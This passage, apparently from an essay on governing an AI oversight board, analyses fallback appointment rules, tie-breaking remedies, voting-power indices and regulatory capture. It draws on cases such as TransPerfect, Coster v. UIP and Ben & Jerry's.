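The arrangement in the second row has no fallback rule, yet it benefits the company almost as much as the one in the third. An empty seat might do the company little harm because it can release models unless the board stops it. Spain's opposition was in a similar position while the old council stayed in office, and so is any government that can appeal to an empty Appellate Body.

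The methods in the last two rows lead to the same compromise, but they differ if the talks fail. The neutral person appoints a moderate, while the coin toss gives the seat to one side's favourite. Real negotiators who dislike gambling would concede more to avoid the toss than the table shows.

The example assumes that each side knows what the other wants and what the fallback would lead to. If the company overestimates how friendly the neutral person is, it may hold out until the deadline even though both sides could have accepted a compromise. A fallback is useful partly because the seat still gets filled after such a mistake.

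### Four kinds of fallback

The Venice Commission usually recommends combining a supermajority requirement with a way to break deadlocks. For the head of an election commission, for example, it suggested a two-thirds vote, or a majority among both government and opposition members, "with a final anti-deadlock mechanism". Venice Commission (2025) compiles its many recommendations of this kind, covering judges, prosecutors, judicial councils and ombudspersons. The difficulty is choosing a mechanism that fills the seat without making the supermajority pointless.

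*Falling thresholds* are the most common choice and often the weakest. Georgia adopted four rounds of voting for the chair and non-party members of its election commission, at least four weeks apart. The first two rounds require two thirds, the third requires three fifths, and the fourth requires a simple majority. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Joint Opinion Revised Draft Amendments to the Election Code* called this a clear improvement, though potentially slow. A party with a simple majority can wait twelve weeks and then elect whomever it likes, so it has a reason to compromise only if twelve weeks without a chair would hurt it. The Venice Commission was later "highly concerned" about another mechanism Georgia adopted for filling vacancies, and found the amendments insufficient to ensure consensus.

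Georgia's final threshold was low enough that one side could meet it alone, and Montenegro's was too high for either side to do so. A falling threshold therefore tends either to give the larger side the seat or to change nothing. Drafters of an AI board's rules cannot know the future balance among voters, so they should not rely on a falling threshold alone.

A *transfer to another appointer* avoids this if the second appointer is neutral, or at least has different loyalties. In Missouri, a commission gives the governor three names for a vacant seat on the state's higher courts. If the governor chooses none within 60 days, the commission chooses one. A governor who refuses all three only gives up the choice, and so has little reason to refuse. But the commission controls both the list and the fallback, so the arrangement is only as balanced as the commission.

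Germany's version is gentler because either chamber may elect the judge after the deadline, and the first to succeed fills the seat. The new judge counts as the original chamber's choice, so that chamber also elects the next successor. A missed deadline therefore does not move the seat permanently, which matters on a small board where every seat counts towards a majority.

If a missed deadline leads to a *random choice from a shortlist*, neither side can be sure of gaining by delay. In Mexico, an evaluation committee draws up lists of five candidates for the national election institute, and the lower house elects members from them by a two-thirds vote. If the parties miss the deadline, the house draws lots. It did so in March 2023 for four members, including the institute's new president. Opposition critics objected that the committee had listed people close to the governing party.

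The draw favours whichever side has more names on the list. If three of the five names on every list favour one side, that side has a 60% chance of winning each seat and a 71% chance of winning a majority on a seven-member board filled entirely this way. Balanced lists help, but seven separate draws between two equal camps would still give one camp six or seven seats one time in eight. Drawing lots is therefore safer for one or two disputed seats than for a whole board. Letting each side strike a name before the draw would also remove the most extreme candidates.

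*Automatic confirmation* gives the seat to a particular candidate when time runs out. In Albania, parliament chooses by a three-fifths vote from the expert panel's three top-ranked candidates. If it fails to do so within 30 days, the top-ranked candidate takes the seat. A party that prefers that candidate therefore has a reason to withhold its votes. The effect would be worse if the company nominated members and they took office unless the ministry objected in time. As with "release unless stopped", the company would win by default, and it could submit its nominees when the ministry was busy or leaderless.

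### Making the deadline hard to dodge

Albania also shows how an appointer can dispute whether a deadline has passed. In 2019 the president filled one of two vacancies on the constitutional court and postponed the other, arguing that it was another appointer's turn. Officials treated the top-ranked candidate as appointed when the 30-day deadline passed, but the president refused to administer the oath. The deadline should run from a date that is hard to dispute, such as the last day of the outgoing member's term, and a new member should be able to take office without any act by the appointer who missed the deadline.

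Under Germany's bill, the three-month period before the fallback starts when the court makes its proposals, which the chamber is supposed to request. A chamber could try to avoid the fallback by never asking, so the Bundestag's explanatory notes say that the court may make proposals without a request. They also call for a precise record of when each chamber votes, so that nobody can dispute which chamber elected a judge first.

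Rules that let members stay on after their terms end need the same care. Montenegro's parliament has been working on a law to extend judges' terms automatically when the court would otherwise lack the majority it needs. The Venice Commission asked parliament to specify how many judges make up that majority and what happens when several leave together, according to Human Rights Action (2026), a Montenegrin campaign group. If two terms end on the same day and the court needs only one of the two judges, the law has to determine which one stays.

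The case for a deadline is stronger for appointing members than for voting. A veto over one release stops only that release, while a veto over appointments can eventually stop every decision the board makes, including those that nobody disputes. An appointment rule without a fallback can still have a purpose, because Smith's defence of the FEC, that neither party should be able to act alone, applies to choosing members as well as to their decisions.

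On an AI board, the fallback appointer could be a retired judge or the head of a scientific academy, with a named substitute in case the first declines. The company and the other appointers should agree on both when they write the rules, before any seat is in dispute. The search for a new member should begin about six months before a term ends, so that the appointment deadline passes while the outgoing member is still in office and no appointer gains from an empty seat.

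## Breaking a tie

A board can split evenly even when its appointers fill every seat on time. The fullest evidence on what happens next comes from companies with two equal owners, who usually share control of the board. When these owners take their disputes to court, judges record the harm the deadlock caused and which remedies failed. But some of those remedies work only if owners can sell their shares, and members of an AI oversight board cannot sell their seats.

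### TransPerfect's two owners

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992. Elting broke off their engagement five years later, but they kept running the company together. It grew to 92 offices and more than 3,500 full-time employees, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017). Elting held 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe held 49 and his mother held one, which allowed TransPerfect to count as majority-owned by women. Shawe treated his mother's share as his own, so the courts regarded the company as split evenly between him and Elting.

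TransPerfect's bylaws provided for three directors, but Elting and Shawe had been the only two since 2007. Electing a third required votes from both sides, so either owner could keep the seat empty.

The trial judge found that each owner blocked the other's proposals on acquisitions, pay, hiring and payouts to force concessions. Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. Shawe refused to sign leases and secretly read Elting's emails. The company made no acquisitions after 2013, although they had generally accounted for 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue. Senior managers called the feud the company's biggest problem, and its finance staff left at an unprecedented rate. TransPerfect remained profitable throughout.

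### What a court must find

In May 2014 Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to appoint a *custodian*, a person who acts for a company whose directors or owners are deadlocked. Section 226 of Delaware's corporate law allows this in three situations:

- The shareholders' votes are split, so a meeting called to elect directors has not replaced those whose terms are over.
- The directors are so divided that the board cannot get the votes it needs, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result.
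- The company has abandoned its business and has not taken steps to wind it up within a reasonable time.

A court can intervene if shareholders cannot elect a board, without any showing of irreparable injury. That showing is required only when the directors are deadlocked. Shawe argued that the injury had to amount to imminent paralysis, which a profitable company could hardly show. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and accepted harm to reputation, customer relationships and staff morale as irreparable injury.

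A court that finds all this may still refuse to appoint a custodian. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) explains that the person requesting one must generally show that the deadlock has lasted a significant time and that milder measures cannot resolve it. In December 2014 the court declined to give TransPerfect a temporary custodian before the trial, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014). A custodian normally keeps the business going and needs a specific court order to sell it.

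### The forced sale

After a six-day trial, the judge appointed a custodian, Robert Pincus, at first only to mediate. Almost four months of mediation failed. In August 2015 the judge considered three options. Doing nothing would have left Elting with shares that, because of Shawe's conduct, nobody was likely to buy at a fair price. Pincus could have joined the board as a third director to break ties, but both owners were young enough to stay for decades, and the judge did not want to supervise the company for that long. The judge therefore ordered the sale of the company. Until the sale went through, Pincus served as third director and could vote on any significant matter on which the owners disagreed.

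The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order on February 13, 2017. The majority agreed that the judge had tried milder measures and that a permanent tie-breaker would be costly and intrusive. Justice Karen Valihura dissented, noting that no Delaware court had ever used section 226 to force a sale over a shareholder's objection. She thought a law should be explicit if it can take away people's shares, and that the judge should have tried a neutral director for a fixed period first. In a 2009 case, *Miller v. Miller*, the court had appointed a custodian for two years to break deadlocks and had forbidden a sale.

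Valihura had a point, since the mediation did little to show whether a tie-breaker with a vote would have worked. But Pincus's experience suggests the role would have been difficult. Shawe sued him twice during the sale, and a group set up by a TransPerfect employee ran advertisements criticising the cost. Pincus could carry on because the court had given him immunity and made the company pay his legal costs. A neutral member of an AI board would need the same protection, because the losing side may have much more money than the member.

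The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018) describes the auction. The custodian's advisers approached about 97 firms, and about 16 made initial offers, valuing the company at $480 million to $1.04 billion. The two leading bidders were Shawe and H.I.G., an investment firm that owned TransPerfect's main competitor. H.I.G.'s $925 million offer was worth $554 million to the owners after taxes and deductions. Shawe agreed to a price of $770 million, which came with fewer conditions and deductions and was worth $574.5 million to them.

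Shawe paid $385 million for Elting's half, or about $287 million after tax. H.I.G. then improved its offer, which would have given Elting about $7.5 million more. Elting asked the court to reject the sale to Shawe, but the court approved it in February 2018, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on May 3, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018).

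The sale ended the deadlock after four years, but it gave the whole company to Shawe, whom the courts had ordered to pay $7.1 million for misconduct during the litigation. The custodian believed that Shawe's lawsuits had kept some bidders away and led others to offer less. TransPerfect, which Shawe now owns, says the court process cost more than $250 million. A remedy that removes one side tends to favour the side that can pay more and fight longer, which on an AI board would usually be the company.

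### A new shareholder ends a tie

Owners can also end a tie by changing who holds votes. Steven Schwat and Wout Coster each owned half of UIP Companies, which provides services to investment properties around Washington, D.C. Coster fell seriously ill, and talks about buying his half, at one point for $2,125,000, ended without a deal. When he died in 2015, his widow, Marion Coster, inherited the shares. Two shareholder meetings in 2018 failed to elect new directors because she and Schwat voted against each other's proposals. The tie benefited Schwat because the existing directors, who were Schwat and two of the company's executives, stayed in office and kept his side in control of the board.

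Marion Coster asked the Court of Chancery for a custodian with full control of the company. The board responded by selling a newly issued one-third stake to Peter Bonnell, one of the two executives on the board. Bonnell paid $41,289.67, a third of the board's $123,869 valuation of the company, with no premium for control. Coster had valued the company at $7.3 million. The sale cut her share from a half to a third, which ended the deadlock she had asked the court to resolve.

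The trial judge first upheld the sale because the price and process were fair. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held that fairness was not enough. The judge also had to ask whether the board had acted for selfish reasons. If the board had acted in good faith but mainly to weaken Coster's vote, it needed a compelling justification.

The judge then found that the directors had mixed motives. They wanted to reduce Coster's leverage, but they had also long promised Bonnell shares and wanted to keep him. And they feared that appointing a custodian with such broad powers would let investors cancel contracts the company depended on.

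The Delaware Supreme Court's *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023) upheld the sale and set out a single test for boards that interfere with a shareholder vote in a contest for control. The board must show that it faced a real threat to an important company interest and that its motives were proper. Its response must be reasonable, go no further than necessary, and neither take away the shareholders' vote nor force them to vote a particular way. The sale passed the test partly because Bonnell could side with Coster, and the two of them could then outvote Schwat. A worse option would have been to issue Schwat a single extra share, which would have given him outright control.

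The trial judge said the case involved many close calls, and it took five years to settle. If a company's managers added a friendly member to an AI board during a dispute, a court might find that they had acted improperly, but only long after the model's release. The rules should therefore prevent any change to the number of seats or how they are filled while a tied motion is pending. They should also name any tie-breaker before a dispute arises.

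### Remedies from mild to severe

The table lists nine ways of dealing with a tie, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Remedy | Who settles the matter | Can the tie continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of seats | The members | Yes, if a member is missing |
| Pause and second vote | The members | Yes |
| Mediation | The members, with help | Yes |
| Casting vote | Usually the chair | No |
| Independent director | A neutral member | Only if the seat is empty |
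| Arbitration | An outsider, for one question | Only if someone can ignore the ruling |
| Provisional director | A person whom a court chooses | No |
| Buy-out | The owner who buys the other's share | Yes, until somebody uses the clause |
| Dissolution | The owners or a court | No, because the company ends |

An odd number of seats prevents fewer ties than it seems to, because absences and vacancies can leave an even number of people voting. If each of seven members independently misses one meeting in five, about half of the meetings that reach a quorum of four have an even number of people present. TransPerfect's board had an odd number of seats, but only two were filled.

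A tie does not always need breaking, because a tied motion fails and the default outcome applies. If the board ties on whether to release a model and the default is to wait, it can run more tests and vote again. A tie is more harmful when the board has to choose something, such as which of two laboratories will test a model, or when doing nothing has serious consequences, as when a suspension is about to lapse.

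A pause can resolve many ties if members are open to changing their minds. Suppose six members split three to three, and each has a 10% chance of switching sides before a second vote, independently of the others. The second vote then breaks the tie 41% of the time, or 58% if each member's chance is 20%. If members vote in blocs, as at the FEC, a pause alone will change little. The board should use the pause to get new information, such as a further test or a written answer from the company to the objectors.

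Mediation depends on both sides wanting a settlement. Elting and Shawe failed to reach one through the Delaware mediation, a separate mediation in New York and several sessions with an official appointed by a New York court. On an AI board, a mediator could ask each camp what test result would change its vote. If both name the same test, the board can commission it. If a camp cannot name any such result, the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, and more testing will not settle it.

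### Casting votes

A chair with a casting vote may either vote as an ordinary member and again if there is a tie, or vote only when there is a tie. If six members are present and the chair has both votes, the chair's side wins every three-to-three split. Section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) give some directors more votes than others, so a Delaware company can adopt either version.

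Two equal owners have good reason to reject a casting vote, since it gives one of them control. They could take turns as chair, but then each would have a reason to put off contested matters until their own turn.

Some chairs follow a convention when they break ties. The Speaker of the British House of Commons, who votes only to break ties, normally votes to allow further debate or to leave the law as it is. A chair who follows such a convention produces the same result as a rule that tied motions fail, so a board with a well-chosen default for ties gains little from giving its chair a tie-breaking vote.

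On an AI board, the chair's casting vote could settle small matters such as the date of a meeting or the choice between two equally qualified testers. It should not settle ties over releases, because whoever chooses the chair would then decide the closest cases. How much power a casting vote gives the chair depends on how the other members vote, which the next section examines.

### Neutral directors and arbitrators

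Companies often add independent directors to break ties between two opposing sides. This works only while those directors stay, as *Bentas v. Haseotes* shows. Four siblings owned a Delaware company in equal shares and sat on its nine-member board with five outside directors. According to FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum*, the siblings split evenly in 1998 and could not elect anyone, so all nine directors stayed on. The five outside directors left during 1999. Two siblings then refused to attend the next shareholders' meeting, and the other two sued. The court appointed a custodian, who concluded three years later that the company had to be sold or split up.

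The outside directors' seats depended on the people whose disputes they might have to settle. A neutral seat on an AI board therefore needs its own fallback appointment rule, with an appointer who belongs to neither side.

In arbitration, an outsider decides a single question without taking a permanent seat. The classic American case is *Ringling Bros.–Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows v. Ringling* (1947). Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley each held 315 of the circus company's 1,000 shares, and John Ringling North held the other 370. Shareholders elected seven directors by *cumulative voting*, which gave each share seven votes that its owner could spread over several candidates or give to one.

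Ringling and Haley had 2,205 votes each. If they voted separately, each could elect two directors, and North's 2,590 votes could then elect three. If they pooled their 4,410 votes, they could give 882 to each of five candidates. North could give only about 863 to each of three, so he would elect just two. The two women had agreed to vote together and, whenever they disagreed, to follow the decision of Karl Loos, a lawyer who had advised them both.

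In 1946 Ringling and Haley disagreed, and Haley's side ignored Loos's instructions. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the agreement was valid and that Haley had broken it. But the agreement had not given Loos or Ringling the power to cast Haley's votes, so the court refused to count them. That left one seat empty and a board that could split evenly, with three directors Ringling had voted for and three North had voted for.

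An arbitration clause for an AI board should make the arbitrator's ruling take effect as the board's own decision, since members who were only told how to vote could refuse. The clause belongs in the company's certificate of incorporation. Directors owe the company their own judgment, so a court might not enforce a private promise to vote as an outsider directs.

Arbitration suits written questions with a clear standard, such as whether the company has met a testing condition, better than questions about how much risk to accept. It also takes time, because the arbitrator must first learn the background that members already have.

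### Directors appointed by a court

Under section 352 of Delaware's corporate law, as set out in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 352*, the Court of Chancery can appoint a *provisional director* instead of a custodian for a *close corporation*, a company with few shareholders that has chosen this legal form. A provisional director must be impartial and has the same vote as any other director, but lacks a custodian's wider powers.

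In her complaint, Marion Coster mainly wanted a neutral tie-breaker for electing directors, but she asked for a custodian with full authority over the company, and the breadth of that authority threatened the company's contracts. A neutral member of an AI board should therefore have only the power to vote on the tied question. The company should also check that its loans and contracts do not let the other party withdraw when a neutral member is appointed.

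Going to court is too slow for a dispute over a release. Elting waited 15 months for a ruling and four years for a result. Section 226 also requires a shareholder to apply, and a deadlock among directors qualifies only if it harms the company's business. A deadlock that endangers the public while the company prospers might not qualify. The law covers some nonprofits, since FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226* requires anyone who seeks a custodian for a charity without shareholders to send a copy of the application to the state's attorney general within a week. It does not cover an outside ethics board that exists only by contract. A court-appointed director is therefore a last resort for a company that can no longer elect its board, and a board still needs a tie-breaking rule.

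### One side names a price, the other buys or sells

Many companies with two owners have a buy-out clause known as a *Texas shootout*. One owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. The first owner has to sell for too little if the price is too low, or pay too much if it is too high. In principle this gives a fair price and always ends the deadlock.

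But owners seldom use these clauses. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) cites a survey of American real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had such clauses and 82% rarely or never used them. The paper also describes how the brewer Carlsberg, which shared a Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle, joined with Heineken to bid for its partner's whole business instead of using the clause. Scottish & Newcastle started arbitration over this and accepted the takeover only after months of negotiation.

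Brooks and colleagues ran an experiment with 116 University of Alberta students to test why this happens. In each of 16 rounds, the computer paired students as equal owners of a business. The business was worth 150 tokens three times in four and 400 otherwise, plus another 100 if one student became the sole owner. One student in each pair could offer to buy the other's half, offer to sell, or name a shootout price. The other student could refuse an offer to buy or sell and keep sharing the business, but had to either buy or sell at a shootout price.

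The experiment had three versions. In one, both students knew what the business was worth. In another, only the student making the offer knew, and in the third, only the student answering it knew.

| Who knew the value | Offers that used the shootout | No deal, business worth 150 | No deal, business worth 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6% to 9% | 14% | 16% |
| Only the student answering | 16% | 24% | 51% |
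| Only the student offering | 28% to 38% | 26% | 39% |

The shootout was unpopular because students who used it gave up bargaining power. If the business was worth 150 while shared and 250 to a single owner, a shootout price of 125 would leave each student with 125. A student who instead offered to buy the other half for 105 would end up with 145, and the other should accept because half of the shared business was worth only 75. Students who did not know the value also risked naming a price that was far too low. If they named 125 when the business was worth 500 to a single owner, a better-informed partner would buy and end up with 375. They would get 125, although half of the shared business had been worth 200.

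The students played for about $17 on average and had no shared history, so the percentages may not apply to real partners. But the survey and the Carlsberg dispute support the same conclusion. Drafters could decide in advance who must name the price. In *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, Landeo and Spier (2013) found, in theory and in a further experiment, that leaving this open led to unequal and inefficient results.

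Only one of these findings applies to an AI oversight body. A remedy that depends on somebody choosing to use it may never be used, so an AI board's tie-breaker should step in automatically after a set number of days. Buyouts would not suit such a body because its members do not own their seats, and letting one camp pay the other to leave would invite capture. The members also aren't the people who bear most of the risk, so a price that satisfied both camps could still leave the public worse off.

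Dissolution is also a poor remedy for a deadlocked AI oversight board. Delaware's section 273 lets either partner in a joint venture with two equal owners seek to dissolve it, and courts have often handled such cases by selling the business whole. TransPerfect fell outside that section only because Shawe's mother held one share. An AI company that could dissolve a deadlocked oversight board would have an incentive to cause the deadlock.

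### A neutral member for an AI board

The most useful of these remedies for an AI board is a neutral member, named in advance, who votes only when needed. On a seven-member board, this person should stand in for a missing member rather than cast an eighth vote. A tie is impossible when all seven members vote yes or no and four votes decide, so the board needs the neutral member only when a seat is empty or when illness or a conflict of interest keeps a member away.

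On a seven-member board that needs five votes to approve a proposal, one empty seat cuts the share of sound proposals that pass from 97% to 89%, if each member independently approves nine in ten of them. Letting the neutral member vote when exactly four of the remaining six are in favour brings the figure back to 97%, and that vote is needed for about one sound proposal in ten. A release still needs five votes out of seven, so the board is no less careful than a full one.

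This design also gives members little reason to stay away deliberately. A member who opposes a release can vote "no", but staying away would give the vote to someone who might vote "yes". An appointer who leaves a seat empty also gives its vote to someone it does not control, which helps only if it expects the neutral member to be more helpful than anyone it could appoint. An alternate chosen by the same appointer would not create this pressure but would preserve the balance between appointers. Alternates are therefore better for short absences, and the neutral member is better for vacancies.

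The neutral member should receive the same papers as everyone else and attend important meetings without voting. Otherwise, they would have to decide the closest cases in a few days without already knowing the evidence. The company should not be able to dismiss the neutral member or set their pay from year to year, and a named substitute should be ready to step in if the member has a conflict of interest.

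### Whether an easy tie-breaker discourages agreement

The main objection to tie-breakers is that they let members stop looking for agreement. If three members expect the neutral member to side with them, they have no reason to compromise with the other three. Economists who study wage disputes call this the *chilling effect* of arbitration.

The Coster case gives the objection some support. The trial judge found that Marion Coster went to court "without making any meaningful effort to negotiate board composition". However, she had spent much of the previous three years discussing a buy-out, so the finding doesn't mean that she had refused to negotiate at all. The directors are a better example, because once they could end the tie by selling shares to Bonnell, they no longer needed an agreement with Coster.

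But having no tie-breaker does not lead people to agree either. Elting and Shawe had none for years, even though both could see the damage to a company in which each had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. In the Alberta experiment, 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal even though both students knew the value of the business and could have gained from one. The fear of deadlock seems most likely to produce agreement between people who trust each other enough to bargain, and these people need a tie-breaker least.

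The objection is strongest when members can predict how the tie-breaker will vote. The board could make the vote harder to predict by agreeing on a pool of three neutral people and drawing one by lot if a second vote fails. The camps would then have a reason to settle before the draw, but all three people would have to keep up with the board's work.

For questions of degree, the rules could instead require the neutral member to choose between the two camps' final proposals, a method American baseball uses to settle players' salaries. Suppose one camp wants 2 weeks of testing and the other wants 10, and both think the neutral member's preference is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8 weeks. The neutral member will pick the proposal closer to that preference, so a camp that asks for too much risks losing to a more moderate rival. If each camp cares only about the average result, their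 best proposals are 4 and 8 weeks. Both camps have then moved halfway to the middle without negotiating, and the remaining gap is easier to close.

This method does not suit a choice between releasing a model and holding it back, because that choice leaves no room for compromise. It also fails if both proposals are unsafe. The neutral member should therefore be free to reject both, and the company would have to keep waiting while the camps wrote new ones.

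## Checking whether one group can take control

A neutral member drawn from a pool can break a tie, but whoever chooses the pool's members then has some influence over the closest decisions. Every remedy for deadlock similarly gives somebody a new power.

| Remedy for deadlock | Who gains power |
|---|---|
| Casting vote | The chair, and whoever chooses the chair |
| Lower voting threshold | The largest group that votes together |
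| Quorum that shrinks with vacancies | Whoever can empty seats |
| Holdover | An appointer who likes the current member |
| Fallback appointment rule | The fallback appointer, and the side it favours |
| Alternates | Whoever decides which alternate attends |
| Release unless stopped | The company |

To judge whether one group could take over a board, a drafter has to consider how the rules divide voting power and how the group could control members by means other than votes.

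### Measuring voting power

A member has voting power if their vote can change the result. The *Banzhaf index* measures this power using every combination of "yes" votes that would pass a motion. A member is *critical* to a combination if the motion would fail without their vote. Their index is the number of combinations in which they are critical, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

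A four-member board that needs three votes can pass a motion with any of the four possible groups of three, or with all four members. In a group of three, everyone is critical. When all four vote "yes", nobody is, because three votes would still be enough. That makes 12 critical positions, three for each member, so each has 25% of the power.

Now give the chair a casting vote, so that the chair and one other member can pass a motion. There are eight winning combinations:

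| Members voting "yes" | Number of combinations | Who is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and one other | 3 | Both |
| Chair and two others | 3 | Only the chair |
| The three others | 1 | All three |
| All four | 1 | Nobody |

The chair is critical six times and each of the others twice, so the chair has 50% of the power and the others 16.7% each. If the other members vote at random, the chair's vote decides 75% of motions, up from 37.5%, although the chair uses the extra vote only in a tie.

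In the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, members join the "yes" side one at a time in a random order. The *pivotal* member is the one whose support makes the motion pass, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which they are pivotal. With the casting vote, the chair is pivotal when joining second or third, so the indices are again 50% for the chair and 16.7% for each other member.

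The two indices can give different results. On a five-member board where a motion needs three votes including the chair's, the chair has 48% of the power by Banzhaf's measure and 60% by Shapley and Shubik's. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement* (2025) uses both, and explains that Banzhaf's index measures influence over the outcome while Shapley and Shubik's reflects a different idea of power. Theorists usually describe that idea as a member's expected share of a prize. Banzhaf's index suits an oversight board better because the board's members have no prize to divide.

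Both indices are most useful for testing what happens when members vote together. The table gives Banzhaf power on a seven-member board.

| How members vote | Votes needed | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent members | 4 | 14.3% each |
| Bloc of three, four independents | 4 | Bloc 63.6%, others 9.1% each |
| Bloc of four, three independents | 4 | Bloc 100%, others none |
| Bloc of four, three independents | 5 | Bloc 70%, others 10% each |
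| Bloc of four against bloc of three | 5 | 50% each |

If four members of a seven-member board always vote together and four votes decide, the other three cannot change any outcome. They still attend and speak, so the board looks like a body of seven from outside. If the four also agree to follow whatever three of them want, three people control the board.

In the last row, the two blocs have equal power even though one is larger, because neither can pass anything alone. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of vote delegation in Germany's Pirate Party, makes the same point with an example of two people, one with four votes and the other with one, who must agree to have any effect.

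A drafter can run the same test on appointers by assuming that members vote as their appointer wishes. If three appointers fill three, two and two seats, and four votes decide, any two appointers can pass a motion, so each has a third of the power. Raising the threshold to five gives the appointer with three seats a veto and 60% of the power, while the other two fall to 20% each. If the company fills those three seats, it could block any decision to stop a release when stopping takes five votes, but it could block only its own products when approval takes five votes. The drafter therefore has to test each kind of decision separately.

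### What the indices leave out

Both indices assume that members are equally likely to vote either way, which *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* calls the uniformity assumption, but real members have leanings. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a paper on the International Monetary Fund's board of governors, cites research showing that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence when a few members hold many votes and many hold very few.

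A bigger limitation is that the indices count only votes. They leave out who informs the members, who pays them, who can remove them and who employs their staff. A company that controls these things can get its way on a board where it has no voting power, as Unilever did at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Routes to capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies gain a lot from a lenient rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the early 1930s tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways faced less competition from trucking.

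Much of the later theory treats capture as a problem of information. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) describes models, beginning with those of Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in which an agency learns something about a firm that the firm wants to hide. The firm will offer the agency up to as much as the secret is worth to it. The government can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting, or by reducing what the firm gains from the agency's silence.

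If an AI company runs the tests and writes the reports, it can influence every board vote without approaching a single member, and the board may never learn what was left out. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI's board did not know the company had released ChatGPT until afterwards. A board needs the right to question staff, see raw test results and hire its own testers without asking the company's permission each time.

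A group can also take control more directly, by offering members pay or future jobs. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes buy a committee for almost nothing. Suppose each of seven members would give up $100,000 to stop a bad release that needs four votes to pass. The company offers each member who votes "yes" a favour worth $110,000 if that vote is decisive and $1,000 if it is not. A member whose vote is decisive gains $10,000 by voting "yes", after subtracting the $100,000 loss, and any other member gains $1,000. All seven therefore vote "yes", so no single vote is decisive and the company pays only $7,000.

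The scheme becomes expensive, at $770,000, if approval must be unanimous, because then every vote is decisive. It also fails if the company cannot see how individuals voted, but a secret ballot would also hide members' votes from the public. For an AI board, banning members from taking jobs, shares or consulting fees from the company for some years after they leave seems better than secrecy, although some of the best-qualified people will not accept such a ban.

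The power to remove members can change votes even if nobody uses it. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. According to Michigan Public, the only reason she received was that her staying on would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A dismissal like that can lead the remaining members of any board to conclude that they could also be removed for disagreeing.

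The power to reappoint members also gives the appointer influence over them, with less publicity. A member who wants a second term has a reason to please the appointer, especially as the first term runs out. A single long, non-renewable term removes this incentive, but members may then start thinking about their next job instead.

Overlapping boards also weaken oversight. If the same four people hold a majority on a company's board and on the board that oversees it, they can approve their own decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its operating company share directors in this way. A smaller overlap matters too. If three of an overseer's seven members also sit on the company's board and vote its way, the company has to persuade only one of the other four to get a majority.

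### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Fried and Reiter describe how Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could prevent the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

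By either index, the nine directors acting together had all the power on the board and Unilever had none. But Unilever controlled the company's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive, who controlled the staff.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. The board says, for instance, that Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. The open conflict began in July 2021, when the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had a sentence added to the announcement saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

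The announcement led to lawsuits and counter-boycotts, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. The directors had wanted to end the sales, but their announcement prompted Unilever to give the licensee permanent rights in June 2022 to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The directors sued, and also accused Unilever of refusing to pay them. They settled that December but sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and breaking its payment promises. Unilever denied censoring the company.

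In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December, a new rule limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. Ben & Jerry's described this as "strengthening governance". The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum had emptied the independent seats without using the removal power, which still belonged to the independent directors.

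In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The judge found that the merger agreement did not let directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue their claims about missed payments.

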